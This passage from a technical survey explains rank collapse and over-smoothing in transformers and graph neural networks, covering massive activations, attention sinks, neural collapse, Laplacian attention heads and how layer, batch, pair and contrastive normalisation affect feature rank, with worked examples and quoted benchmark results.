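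Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a bound for the general case. Let $c$ be the first token's squared length divided by the total squared length of the others, and let $\alpha$ be the average squared cosine between the first token and the others, weighted by their squared lengths. The share of the matrix's squared size along its largest direction is then at least

$$\frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}.$$

In the example, $\alpha=0$ and $c$ is about 1,001, so the share is at least 99.9%. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the bound nearly matched the measured values, so the first token accounted for almost all of the compression there.

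To test the cause directly, they removed the feedforward block's contribution to the first token in the first layer of LLaMA3 8B and left everything else in place. The normalised entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 in the later layers instead of falling to 0.02. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up the large activation in several stages, and the compression disappeared only when the researchers removed every stage. Gemma 7B reaches the same imbalance by starting with a large first token and shrinking the others.

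The same intervention in LLaMA3 8B also removed the attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of the attention whatever the text is about. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues count a head as having a sink if its average attention to the first token is at least 0.3. In the middle layers, 85% to 100% of heads met this condition without the intervention, and none did with it. In some other models, sinks persisted after the compression was gone.

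A sink also makes the attention matrix nearly rank one. If every token attends only to the first, every row of the matrix is (1, 0, …, 0), and the head adds the same vector to every token. The first token's value vector is usually close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing and the skip connection carries the tokens forward almost unchanged. A sink can therefore effectively turn off a head and keep it from mixing tokens, even though the attention matrix looks like the worst case of the smoothing described earlier.

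### Removing the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the share of centred variance along the largest direction in a middle layer, using Wikipedia text in pieces of up to 128 tokens. They recomputed that direction after leaving out the first token of each piece, and again after also leaving out any special tokens, such as the start-of-text marker.

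| Model | All tokens | Without the first token | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The stable rank of centred features is one divided by this share, so leaving out one token per text raises it from 1.03 to about 26 in GPT-2 and from 1.04 to about 35 in Llama, even though the remaining tokens are unchanged.

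In Qwen 2.5 and Pythia, the dominant direction remains after the first token is dropped, probably because other tokens also have very large activations. Results for the related model Qwen3 8B support this. When Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of tokens whose vectors were more than five times the median length, the dominant direction's share at layer 7 fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. Filtering by length is therefore safer than dropping the first token.

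Large activations also occur outside next-token models. In DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, one direction accounted for 96% of the variance after layer 8, compared with 4% in a version trained with registers, which are extra tokens where the model can store such values instead.

The small amount of variance outside the dominant direction still matters for predictions. Delisle and Tan studied sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each feature vector from a few learned directions, and inserted the rebuilt vectors into the language model. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a standard autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 32% of the variance outside the dominant direction. When they handled the dominant direction separately, with the same number of coefficients, the missed share fell to 20%. This changed the total variance explained by only about 0.015 percentage points but lowered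 the language model's loss from 2.505 to 2.465.

The model also depends on the dominant direction. Autoencoders trained without the very long vectors reconstructed them badly, and GPT-2's loss was 5.32 with these autoencoders, compared with 4.11 with the standard one. Removing the direction therefore helps when measuring the other features, but removing it from the model itself harms performance.

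### Are compressed layers better layers?

The middle layers of language models often provide the best features for other tasks. *Layer by Layer* found that the best intermediate layer beat the last layer by 2% to 16% on average, depending on the model, across 32 tasks such as classifying and clustering texts. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also found that features from 25% to 75% of the depth, where entropy is lowest, work best for such tasks. They suggest that compression helps by discarding irrelevant detail. In their experiments, next-token prediction kept improving up to the last layer.

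Their own explanation of the dip weakens this argument. If one token's huge activation causes the low entropy, we can infer little from it about whether the other tokens have lost detail. The last layers may be worse for classification simply because they specialise in choosing the next word. Researchers could test this directly by removing the large activation and checking whether the middle layers still give the best features.

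The evidence from individual models is also mixed. In Evo, a model of DNA sequences, effective rank peaked at layers 9 and 10 and dropped at layer 11, where the first token's activations surged. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) recommends layer 10, just before the drop, for predicting drug resistance in species the classifier has not seen. By contrast, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) found that in Llama3 8B, higher entropy in the intermediate layers went with worse performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (correlation −0.43).

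### Neural collapse in classifiers

Low rank has a clearer benefit in classifiers. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training, when a classifier already fits its training data. The features of all examples in a class converge to the class mean, and the class means spread out evenly. The weights of the final layer line up with these means, and the network ends up assigning each example to the class with the nearest mean.

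With $C$ classes, evenly spread means have equal distances from their overall average, and any two of them have a cosine similarity of

$$-\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

Three class means form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. With $C$ classes, the centred features have rank $C-1$, and their nonzero singular values are equal if the classes are equally common. A ten-class network with 512 feature dimensions therefore uses nine of them.

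Nine directions are enough because the classifier's softmax depends only on the differences between the ten class scores. The collapse also pushes the classes as far apart as a fixed feature length allows. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (Zhang and Papyan, 2026) cites later proofs that neural collapse is optimal for standard training objectives under certain assumptions. But the exact pattern needs at least $C-1$ dimensions for $C$ classes, so a network with 768 dimensions cannot reach it on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

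The same collapse can make the features nearly useless for another task. The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 fall into 20 groups of five. If a network trained on the 20 groups collapsed completely, all five classes in a group would have the same feature vector. A new classifier using these features could do no better than guess among the five, which gives 20% accuracy on the 100 classes. The same features, with rank 19, would be perfect for classifying the 20 groups.

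### Transformers that improve with more smoothing

Zhang and Papyan tested whether Transformers can benefit from smoothing within a single image or text. An ordinary attention head adds $PXW$ to the tokens, where $P$ is the attention matrix and $W$ combines the value and output weights. In some heads, they replaced this with

$$(I-P)\,XW.$$

These Laplacian heads add a multiple of the difference between each token and its attention-weighted average. The change adds no parameters.

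With two tokens of values 1 and 3, uniform attention, $W=-0.5$ and no normalisation, an ordinary head adds −1 to both tokens, which lowers their mean but leaves their difference at 2. A Laplacian head moves them to 1.5 and 2.5, which halves the difference and leaves the mean unchanged. With $W=+0.5$, the Laplacian head would push them apart, so the network can learn whether to smooth or sharpen.

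Zhang and Papyan trained image classifiers, self-supervised image models and language models with different numbers of Laplacian heads, using the same training recipe within each comparison. The table gives averages over three or four runs:

| Task | No Laplacian heads | Best number of Laplacian heads | All heads Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 95.35% | 95.88% (11 of 12) | 95.86% |
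| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 75.12% | 77.04% (12 of 12) | 77.04% |
| ImageNet, accuracy | 81.45% | 82.73% (3 of 12) | 82.32% |
| ImageNet, linear classifier on self-supervised features | 72.08% | 73.34% (3 of 6) | 72.94% |
| Dividing images into labelled regions, overlap score | 30.27% | 32.11% (3 of 6) | 30.04% |
| Text prediction with 1.45 billion parameters, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.6850 | 0.6790 (15 of 15) | 0.6790 |

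The trained networks used the heads to smooth. In the image classifiers, the tokens of one image grew more similar with depth than in the ordinary network, and differences between classes made up a larger share of the variance. A standard over-smoothing measure would therefore have rated the more accurate networks as more over-smoothed. In the language models, fewer directions captured 99% of the variance within a text.

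Smoothing should be harmless in image classification because all tokens of an image share one label. Segmentation, which divides an image into regions, depends on differences between tokens, and the segmentation gain disappeared when every head was Laplacian. The self-supervised models kept most of their classification gain at that setting. This fits the idea that the task determines how much smoothing is useful, although the segmentation scores varied by about a percentage point between runs.

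Smoothing itself may not have caused the gains, because a Laplacian head also gives each token direct access to its own features, which an ordinary head does not. Comparing networks whose heads can only smooth with networks whose heads can only sharpen would help separate the two explanations.

A different change to attention improved language models while reducing rank collapse. *Integral Transformer* (Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2025) averages several sets of attention scores before applying softmax. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, making this change in only the upper half of the layers raised the average over eight benchmarks from 47.2% to 48.9% and reduced collapse in the upper layers. In smaller models, changing only the lower half gave 39.0%, slightly below the 39.8% of a standard Transformer. Better language models can evidently have either more or less concentrated features,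 so a change in rank alone is weak evidence about quality.

### Rank as a predictor of transfer

The case for high rank is strongest when nobody knows the later task in advance. Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning*, describe this as the usual situation in self-supervised learning, which aims at features that serve many tasks. Discarding a direction that is useless for one task is risky because it may be essential for another.

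RankMe (Garrido et al., 2023) uses effective rank to estimate how well self-supervised features will work on later tasks. *Layer by Layer* notes that scores of this kind often correlate strongly with accuracy in computer vision. The gain that Hua and colleagues got from decorrelating features also suggests that higher rank goes with better performance.

We would also expect this from geometry, because more dimensions leave more room between classes. A linear classifier can separate any number of classes in two dimensions if their features sit around a circle. But 100 evenly spaced classes would be only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise would make the classifier mistake one class for its neighbour.

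Contrastive training itself favours varied features. For a batch of $N$ examples, *Layer by Layer* gives the bound

$$\log N-\text{loss}\le H,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the features across the dataset. With 1,024 examples and a loss of 2, $H$ is at least 4.9, which corresponds to about 139 equally used directions. That last step treats ordinary entropy as if it were the entropy of the singular values, so the figure is only a rough guide.

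Lower-rank features sometimes give better accuracy. In Zhang and Papyan's self-supervised models with Laplacian heads, fewer directions captured 99.9% of the features' variance, but ImageNet accuracy was higher. This does not directly contradict RankMe, because Zhang and Papyan measured variance across the tokens within each image, while RankMe is computed across the images in a dataset.

*Layer by Layer* also found a strong association between entropy and task performance across the layers of Pythia 410M. However, it used distance correlation, which is never negative, so the result doesn't show whether higher or lower entropy goes with better performance.

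Low rank plausibly harms retrieval. A search system has to distinguish passages that differ in small details, and *ShiftRAG* argues that the falling rank of late layers removes the variation among tokens needed to do this. The drop in rank alone cannot prove this, since a few token vectors with very large norms could also cause it. A more direct test is to train the same simple classifier on an earlier and a later layer to tell such passages apart. If it succeeds only on the earlier layer, the later layer has either lost the distinction or stored it in a form the classifier cannot use.

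## What batch, layer and pair normalisation preserve

Almost every deep network contains normalisation layers, mainly to keep features at a workable scale. These layers also affect collapse, in a way that depends on whether they rescale each row, each column or the whole feature matrix.

Most of these layers have two steps. Centring subtracts an average, and scaling divides by a measure of size. Let $C_m=I-\frac1m\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of $m$ ones. Multiplying $X$ by $C_n$ on the left subtracts the average row from every row, and multiplying by $C_d$ on the right subtracts each row's mean from its entries. $D$ is a diagonal matrix of scaling factors, and $c$ is a single number.

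| Layer | Centring | Scaling | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | subtracts the average row | each column separately | $C_nXD$ |
| Layer normalisation | subtracts each row's average entry | each row separately | $DXC_d$ |
| RMSNorm | none | each row separately | $DX$ |
| Pair normalisation | subtracts the average row | the whole matrix at once | $c\,C_nX$ |

None of these formulas can raise the exact rank, because they only multiply $X$ by other matrices. Scaling by nonzero factors preserves the exact rank, and centring lowers it by at most one. The learned shift that often follows adds the same vector to every row, which can raise the rank by at most one.

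The effective rank can change much more. Two perpendicular columns with mean zero and lengths 1 and 0.01 have an effective rank of 1.06. Batch normalisation gives them equal lengths, which raises the effective rank to 2. Pair normalisation multiplies both columns by the same number, which leaves the effective rank at 1.06.

### The argument that layer normalisation plays no role

Dong and colleagues argued that layer normalisation cannot prevent rank collapse. Leaving out the shifts, they write a normalised attention layer as

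$$PXW\,D^{-1}=PX\,\tilde W,\qquad \tilde W=WD^{-1}.$$

The scaling then becomes part of the weights, and the layer looks like ordinary attention with different weights.

But $D^{-1}$ scales columns in this formula, as batch normalisation does. Wu and colleagues point out that layer normalisation scales each token separately, so the matrix belongs on the left, as $DPXW$, where it can't be absorbed into the weights. The argument would be incomplete even for column scaling, because $\tilde W$ grows when the features shrink, and Dong and colleagues' collapse theorem requires bounded weights.

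Multiplying on the left cannot raise the exact rank either, so the claim holds for a single application. However, rescaling the tokens changes the next attention layer's average. Uniform attention over the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 0.1) gives (0.5, 0.05), which points in almost the same direction as the first token. If RMSNorm first rescales both tokens to length one, the average is (0.5, 0.5).

### When normalised tokens still collapse

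Wu and colleagues study attention followed by scaling each token to length one, without skip connections or feedforward blocks. They prove that tokens still converge exponentially to a single point if every value matrix is orthogonal. If the tokens start on one side of some plane through the origin, averaging brings their directions together. The value matrices don't undo this because they preserve the angles between tokens, and rescaling doesn't because it leaves each token's direction unchanged.

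The theorem requires linearly independent starting tokens and a mask that lets information pass between every pair, directly or through other tokens. A causal mask does not meet the second condition, but the result still holds with a causal mask if no two tokens start more than 90 degrees apart.

Token directions can still cluster when a transformer has skip connections. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (Karagodin, Ge and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a continuous-time model whose query, key and value matrices are all the identity. In this model, the placement of normalisation mostly changes how fast the tokens cluster. For tokens that start perpendicular, the gap between their cosine similarity and 1 eventually shrinks like $e^{-2t}$ with depth $t$ under Post-Norm, but only like $1/t^2$ under Pre-Norm.

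### Two tokens that stay apart

Other value matrices give a different result. Wu and colleagues' example has two tokens with two features each and a causal mask. The query and key weights are zero, so the first token attends only to itself, and the second divides its attention equally between the two. The value matrix is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&w\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad w>1,$$

which adds $w$ times the first feature to the second. If the first token starts with a positive first feature, its second feature grows relative to the first at every layer, and its direction converges to (0, 1).

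Suppose the first token is already at (0, 1), and let $w=2$. Attention and the value matrix then turn a second token at $(x,y)$ into

$$\tfrac12\,(x,\;2x+y+1),$$

and normalisation rescales the result to length one. The table follows the second token from two starting points, and repeats one of them without normalisation.

| Layer | Normalised, from (−1, 0) | Normalised, from (1, 0) | Not normalised, from (−1, 0) |
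|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.71, −0.71) | (0.32, 0.95) | (−0.50, −0.50) |
| 2 | (−0.53, −0.85) | (0.12, 0.99) | (−0.25, −0.25) |
| 3 | (−0.50, −0.86) | (0.05, 1.00) | (−0.13, 0.13) |
| 4 | (−0.50, −0.87) | (0.03, 1.00) | (−0.06, 0.44) |
| 10 | (−0.50, −0.87) | (0.00, 1.00) | (−0.001, 0.98) |

The token in the first column settles at (−0.50, −0.87), well away from the first token. From there, averaging moves it to (−0.25, 0.07), and the value matrix then moves it to (−0.25, −0.43). This is the same direction at half the length, so normalisation returns the token to (−0.50, −0.87). Without normalisation, the token stays at half length, and the first token, which has not shrunk, soon dominates the average.

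Normalisation prevents collapse for only some inputs. With $w=2$ and the first token at (0, 1), about 42% of the possible starting directions lead to the separated state, and nearly all the others lead to collapse.

Wu and colleagues extend this to $N$ tokens with $d$ features. Under a causal mask, a single choice of weights can have equilibria of every rank $k$ from 1 to the smaller of $N$ and $d$, with at least $2^k$ of them at each rank. They also prove that a set of starting inputs with nonzero volume never converges to rank one. They do not prove that tokens reach the high-rank equilibria, which in their simulations attracted tokens only from fairly small regions.

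Even the equilibria of full rank are nearly one-dimensional. When $N=d$, their stable rank is at most

$$\frac{N}{N-(N-1)/w^2}.$$

The construction that allows every rank uses $w\ge N$. With ten tokens and $w=10$, the exact rank can be ten, but the stable rank is at most 1.01.

Wu and colleagues tested this effect by running 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts through BERT with different components removed. With random weights and attention alone, the tokens' distance from their average fell towards zero. Adding only layer normalisation kept this distance stable and well above zero. The distance depends on the size of the features, so some of the fall without normalisation may reflect shrinking features. With trained weights, layer normalisation helped only when combined with the other components.

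### Exact rank, effective rank and long-run behaviour

Cirrincione proves that layer normalisation without a learned shift preserves exact rank, assuming that no token has the same value in every feature, no combination of tokens equals a constant vector, and no learned scale is zero. Centring then loses no direction, and the scaling is reversible.

Cirrincione also claims that layer normalisation preserves affine rank, the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the tokens. This isn't true in general. The points (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1) lie on a line, but scaling them to length one moves them onto an arc, which spans two dimensions. The same happens under layer normalisation if the points are given in coordinates within the space of zero-mean features.

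The result on exact rank is compatible with Wu and colleagues' example. After ten layers the two tokens have exact rank two, with or without normalisation, because the attention and value matrices are both invertible and so no finite number of layers can remove a direction completely. But the tokens' effective rank is 1.67 with normalisation and 1.004 without. Cirrincione concludes that layer normalisation neither prevents nor accelerates collapse, but preserving exact rank at each step does not imply this.

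A single normalisation layer can also raise or lower the effective rank. In the earlier example of 1,000 perpendicular tokens, where the first was 1,000 times as long as the others, scaling all tokens to length one raises the effective rank from 63 to 1,000. Suppose instead that one token is (1, 0) and the other 99 are (0, 0.1). The two directions are almost equally strong, so the effective rank is about 2. Scaling the tokens to length one makes the second direction much stronger than the first, and the effective rank falls to 1.36.

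Wu and colleagues also found that in trained BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT models, the matrix of token representations mostly kept full rank across the layers, even as the tokens' average absolute cosine similarity rose.

### What layer normalisation removes from a graph

Layer normalisation removes any positive factor that scales a whole row, apart from the effect of the small constant $\epsilon$. In an over-smoothed graph convolutional network, every node's representation is the same vector scaled by the square root of the node's degree. Layer normalisation removes this scaling and makes the representations identical, so collapse onto a line becomes complete collapse, although the exact rank is one both before and after.

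Tomar and Das (2026), in *Placing Degree Scales After LayerNorm*, tested whether losing the degree information matters. They trained three-layer graph attention networks on node-selection tasks, such as finding a large set of nodes with no edges between them. Multiplying each node's features by the inverse square root of its degree before layer normalisation changed performance by between −0.4% and +0.6%, and none of these changes was significant. Applying the same factor after normalisation improved performance by 0.5% to 9.7%. A constant factor in the same place had little effect except on graphs with a few nodes of very high degree, so most of the gain evidently came from the degree information.

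### Column scaling in graph networks

Batch normalisation has a better-understood effect on graph networks. Scholkemper, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Connections and Normalization Can Provably Prevent Oversmoothing in GNNs*, analyse networks without activations, in which each layer computes

$$X'=\mathrm{BN}(\hat AXW).$$

There is a proof that, with random weights, the features almost surely keep a minimum distance from the graph's dominant pattern. Batch normalisation gives every feature column a fixed length, so growth in the features cannot explain this result.

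With $k$ feature columns, the features converge exponentially to the space spanned by the top $k$ eigenvectors of the centred aggregation matrix $C_n\hat A$. Each eigenvector is a pattern over the graph's nodes. If $\lambda_i$ is the $i$-th largest eigenvalue by absolute value, a weaker pattern $q > k$ shrinks by a factor of $|\lambda_q/\lambda_k|$ per layer. A network with 32 columns can therefore keep 32 patterns, but its deep layers lose finer ones.

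This limits which patterns can survive, and the features need not use all $k$ of them. On the three-node path, for example, normalising each column left two columns that were nearly identical apart from their sign. The weights can undo this by mixing the columns. Adding the two cancels their shared pattern and leaves a tiny remainder of the other pattern, which batch normalisation enlarges to full size. The three nodes then form an equilateral triangle, with an effective rank of 2. Scholkemper and colleagues prove that suitable weights can recover all $k$ patterns in this way if none has eigenvalue zero.

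Batch normalisation cannot create variety from nothing, though. If every node starts with the same features, the linear network stays at rank one.

### Pair normalisation keeps the spread and loses the shape

Zhao and Akoglu (2019), in *PairNorm*, designed a normalisation layer specifically against over-smoothing. It subtracts the average row $\bar x$ and rescales the whole matrix:

$$x_i'=s\,\frac{x_i-\bar x}{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_j\|x_j-\bar x\|^2}}.$$

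Pair normalisation keeps the sum of squared distances between all ordered pairs of nodes at $2n^2s^2$ in every layer. Graph convolution pulls neighbours together, so with this sum fixed, nodes that share no edge must move apart on average.

Pair normalisation fixes the total squared distance between node features, but not how the features are spread across dimensions. In a network without activations, dividing all features by one number does not change the relative sizes of their eigenvector components. Apart from this rescaling, pair normalisation only replaces $\hat A$ with $C_n\hat A$, where $C_n$ subtracts the mean over nodes. Repeated multiplication therefore still drives the features towards the dominant eigenvector of $C_n\hat A$.

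Scholkemper and colleagues confirmed this in untrained 256-layer networks on Cora. Without activations, pair normalisation kept the features away from the original dominant pattern, but their rank collapsed. Batch normalisation kept the rank above two. A centred pattern is neither constant nor proportional to the square root of degree, so by Roth's definition the pair-normalised network has rank collapse without over-smoothing, and a standard over-smoothing measure would not detect the collapse.

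With activation functions, features no longer lost rank under pair normalisation. Scholkemper and colleagues suggest that centring and the activation function together prevent the collapse, but they leave the explanation open.

### Feeding the initial features back in

Skip connections to the initial features preserve something different. With a connection of strength $\alpha$, each layer computes

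$$X^{(t+1)}=(1-\alpha)\hat AX^{(t)}W_1^{(t)}+\alpha X^{(0)}W_2^{(t)}.$$

If the weights are the identity, a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ does not vanish at infinite depth. Its size approaches

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-(1-\alpha)\lambda}$$

times the initial value. For $\alpha=0.1$, this is 1 for $\lambda=1$ and 0.18 for $\lambda=0.5$.

Scholkemper and colleagues prove that, with learned weights, such a linear network can produce exactly those features whose columns are linear combinations of the columns of $X^{(0)},\hat AX^{(0)},\hat A^2X^{(0)}$ and so on. The initial features therefore determine what a deep network can compute, whereas under batch normalisation the graph determines the limiting space regardless of the input. The skip connection depends on informative inputs. If all nodes start with the same features on a graph where every node has the same degree, every combination is also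 constant across nodes.

They also argue that random weights probably preserve part of the initial signal at each layer. Their stated lower bound on this probability rises with the amount of signal to be preserved, which cannot be right. A weaker claim holds, because fresh random weights almost surely do not cancel the initial features exactly. But this concerns only the signal's absolute size, and preserving that was not enough to prevent collapse in Roth's untrained networks with doubled weights.

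### When centring removes graph information

In Scholkemper and colleagues' analysis of batch normalisation, scaling prevents the collapse, but centring can remove information that distinguishes graphs. Suppose every node starts with the feature 1 and the network sums over neighbours. Every node then gets the value 2 in a graph where all nodes have two neighbours, and 3 in a graph where all nodes have three. Centring turns both values into 0, so the network can no longer distinguish the graphs.

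On graphs with unequal degrees, the loss is only partial. Scholkemper and colleagues show that centring weakens patterns that depend only on a node's structural position, and that the original dominant pattern is no longer an eigenvector. If all nodes start with identical features, an ordinary graph network can compute only these patterns. GraphNorm, an earlier layer that learns what share of the mean to subtract, has the same problem unless it learns to subtract nothing.

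Centring can also erase the input to a graph classifier. If a network centres the node features of each graph and then averages them, the result is the zero vector for every graph. In Scholkemper and colleagues' tests on PROTEINS, a collection of protein graphs, graph convolutional networks reached 59.6% accuracy with pair normalisation and 70.5% without normalisation. The standard deviation with pair normalisation was zero, as one would expect if the networks always predicted the same class.

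GraphNormv2 subtracts a learned combination of the graph's leading eigenvectors instead of the mean. It can match ordinary centring, but it can also leave the patterns in those eigenvectors intact. This requires computing the eigenvectors first.

### Accuracy at 20 layers

Scholkemper and colleagues compared these layers in trained graph convolutional networks. The shallow networks had three or five layers, whichever did better in validation.

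| Normalisation | Cora, shallow | Cora, 20 layers | OGB-Arxiv, shallow | OGB-Arxiv, 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 46.0% | 67.4% | 6.0% |
| Pair | 84.2% | 82.3% | 63.0% | 44.0% |
| GraphNorm | 85.1% | 80.5% | 68.3% | 56.3% |
| Batch | 85.2% | 84.0% | 68.3% | 56.7% |
| GraphNormv2 | 85.8% | 84.8% | 68.3% | 57.4% |

On Cora, normalisation recovered almost all the accuracy lost with depth. On the much larger OGB-Arxiv, even the best 20-layer network was about 11 percentage points less accurate than the shallow ones. Normalisation therefore made deep networks usable here, but no more accurate than shallow ones. Zhao and Akoglu had acknowledged the same limitation of pair normalisation, and noted that two to four layers are enough for the usual benchmarks. They found a clear benefit from depth only after removing the features of many nodes, which forces the network to gather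 information from further away.

Park and colleagues attribute the benefit of batch normalisation to preventing features from shrinking to zero, so these gains need not come from preserving directions. Pair normalisation helps separate the two explanations, because it fixes the overall size of the features but does not balance the columns. On Cora, it achieved most of the gain of batch normalisation, which supports Park and colleagues' explanation. On OGB-Arxiv, batch normalisation was almost 13 points better than pair normalisation, so balancing the columns may matter more there. The comparison is imperfect, because activations can maintain the rank of a pair-normalised network.

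The results also vary widely with depth and training set-up. For 64-layer networks on Cora, Karol quotes figures from earlier work of only 35.3% with batch normalisation and 44.0% with pair normalisation. On Pubmed, the figures were 69.3% and 71.2%.

In GraphSAGE, a graph network that averages over neighbours, batch normalisation lowered accuracy on Cora from 85.0% to 32.1% in shallow networks and from 83.3% to 30.1% at 20 layers, where GraphNormv2 reached 85.9%. Scholkemper and colleagues suspect centring, because the dominant pattern of such a network is constant across nodes and centring removes it entirely. The failure probably has another cause, because a constant pattern contains no information about which node belongs to which class. A graph attention network also has this dominant pattern, yet batch normalisation raised its 20-layer accuracy on Cora from 79.2% to 85.8%.

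## Normalisation layers designed to push features apart

Unlike batch, layer and pair normalisation, ContraNorm compares different items' features with one another. Guo and colleagues adapted this layer from contrastive learning. It moves each row of the feature matrix away from a weighted average of all the rows, in which the rows most similar to the one being moved count most.

### From a training loss to a layer

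Contrastive learning uses a uniformity loss to measure how tightly features crowd together. For features $x_1,\dots,x_n$, usually scaled to length one, a common form is

$$\mathcal L(X)=\sum_i\log\sum_j\exp\!\left(\frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{\tau}\right).$$

The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant. A small $\tau$ makes the loss depend mostly on each item's nearest neighbours.

Let $P=\mathrm{softmax}(XX^\top/\tau)$, so that row $i$ of $P$ holds item $i$'s similarities to all items, turned into weights that sum to one. Moving $x_i$ changes the loss through item $i$'s own sum and also through its part in every other item's sum. The gradient therefore has two terms:

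$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial X}=\frac1\tau\,(P+P^\top)X.$$

In ordinary contrastive training, backpropagation carries this gradient to the weights. Guo and colleagues instead take one descent step on the features themselves, as part of the forward pass. They absorb the constant into a step size $s$, drop the term with $P^\top$, and apply layer normalisation to the result:

$$\mathrm{ContraNorm}(X)=\mathrm{LayerNorm}(X-s\,PX).$$

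If $P$ is symmetric, the two terms are equal, so dropping one only halves the step. Otherwise, the step no longer follows the gradient exactly and may not lower the loss.

An attention head whose query, key and value matrices are all the identity computes $PX$, an average over the tokens. A Transformer with a skip connection can add such an average to each token, while ContraNorm subtracts it. In the analysis by Dovonon and colleagues, the subtraction corresponds to weights $H=-sI$, whose negative eigenvalues make the differences between tokens more prominent.

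The table shows what the step does to three items with two features each, using $\tau=1$ and $s=0.5$. Items $a$ and $b$ are similar, and $c$ points the opposite way.

| Item | Before | After subtracting | Angle before | Angle after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (1, 0) | (0.57, −0.06) | 0° | −6° |
| $b$ | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.54, 0.21) | 16° | 22° |
| $c$ | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, −0.02) | 180° | 181° |

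The subtraction shrinks what $a$ and $b$ have in common but barely changes their difference, so the distance between them stays at 0.28. The distance grows to 0.49 only when rescaling returns the vectors to length one. The layer therefore needs both the subtraction and the rescaling to push the vectors apart.

When the similarity scores are small, softmax is nearly linear, and the step splits into two simpler operations:

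$$X-s\,PX\approx X-s\,\mathbf 1\bar x^\top-\frac s\tau\,X\Sigma,$$

where $\bar x$ is the average row and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. The first operation subtracts part of the average row, which counteracts complete collapse. The second shrinks each direction in proportion to its variance, which counteracts dimensional collapse. The second effect can be quite weak. With $s=0.1$ and $\tau=1$, a direction with variance 0.5 shrinks by 5% and a direction with variance 0.01 by 0.1%.

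### Cost, and a version for large graphs

The matrix $P$ has $n^2$ entries, and computing the update takes time proportional to $n^2d$. For the tokens of a short text, this is about as much computation as one more attention head. For OGB-Arxiv, with 169,343 nodes, $P$ would have 29 billion entries and take up about 115 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

For large graphs, Guo and colleagues compare the feature columns instead of the nodes:

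$$X-s\,X\,\mathrm{softmax}(X^\top X).$$

This takes time proportional to $nd^2$, and with 32 columns the similarity matrix has only 1,024 entries. The method pushes columns apart, which directly reduces correlation between features.

Separating rows and decorrelating columns are closely related goals. The squared entries of $XX^\top$ and of $X^\top X$ have the same sum, $\sum_k\sigma_k^4$. Making rows of fixed length less similar lowers this sum, as does making columns of fixed length less correlated. For features of a given total size, the sum is smallest when all singular values are equal. Softmax breaks the exact correspondence, so the two versions of ContraNorm can still behave differently.

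### What the two propositions prove

Guo and colleagues prove one result about variance and one about effective rank. Neither covers the layer normalisation.

The variance result concerns the update $(1+s)X-sPX$ with $s$ between 0 and 1. This is the same as subtracting with a step of $s/(1+s)$ and then enlarging everything by $1+s$. The result depends on the matrix

$$M=C_n(I-P)+(I-P)^\top C_n,$$

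where $C_n$ subtracts the average row as before. If $M$ has no negative eigenvalue, the variance of the features does not fall. $M$ always has an eigenvalue of zero, belonging to the pattern that is constant across items, so the bound can never guarantee an increase.

The condition holds whenever $P$ is symmetric, but it can fail when a few long vectors receive most of the weight. Take four tokens with one feature each, at 3, 1, −1 and −3, with $\tau=1$ and $s=0.5$. The token at 1 has its highest similarity with the token at 3, so its weighted average is about 2.7, and the update moves it to 0.16. The outer tokens stay close to ±3. The variance falls from 5 to 4.5, although the update is meant to push tokens apart.

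The result on effective rank replaces $P$ with the raw similarities $XX^\top$:

$$X'=(1+s)X-s\,XX^\top X.$$

This update leaves the directions of the feature matrix alone and changes each singular value separately:

$$\sigma'=(1+s)\,\sigma-s\,\sigma^3.$$

Values above 1 shrink, and values between 0 and 1 grow. With a step of 0.1, singular values of 2, 1 and 0.5 change as follows:

| | Singular values | Effective rank | Sum of squares |
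|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 1, 0.5 | 2.60 | 5.25 |
| After | 1.4, 1.0, 0.54 | 2.80 | 3.25 |

The effective rank rises even though the features shrink overall, mostly because the largest singular value shrinks relative to the others. Singular values that are exactly zero stay at zero.

Guo and colleagues state the result for every step size with $1+s(1-\sigma_{\max}^2)>0$, which keeps the new singular values positive. But their proof also assumes that the singular values stay in the same order, which small steps ensure but this condition does not. For example, singular values of 2 and 1 with $s=0.33$ meet the condition and become 0.02 and 1. The effective rank falls from 1.89 to 1.10 because the step shrinks the larger value almost to zero.

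The theory therefore makes it plausible that ContraNorm counteracts dimensional collapse, but does not prove this for the layer Guo and colleagues actually use.

### Small gains in Transformers

Adding ContraNorm to BERT raised its average validation score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 82.59 to 83.39. The average on the hidden test data rose less, from 79.1 to 79.5.

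Guo and colleagues also trained DeiT-small, an image Transformer, on ImageNet at three depths:

| Blocks | Without ContraNorm | With ContraNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 77.32% | 77.80% |
| 16 | 78.25% | 79.04% |
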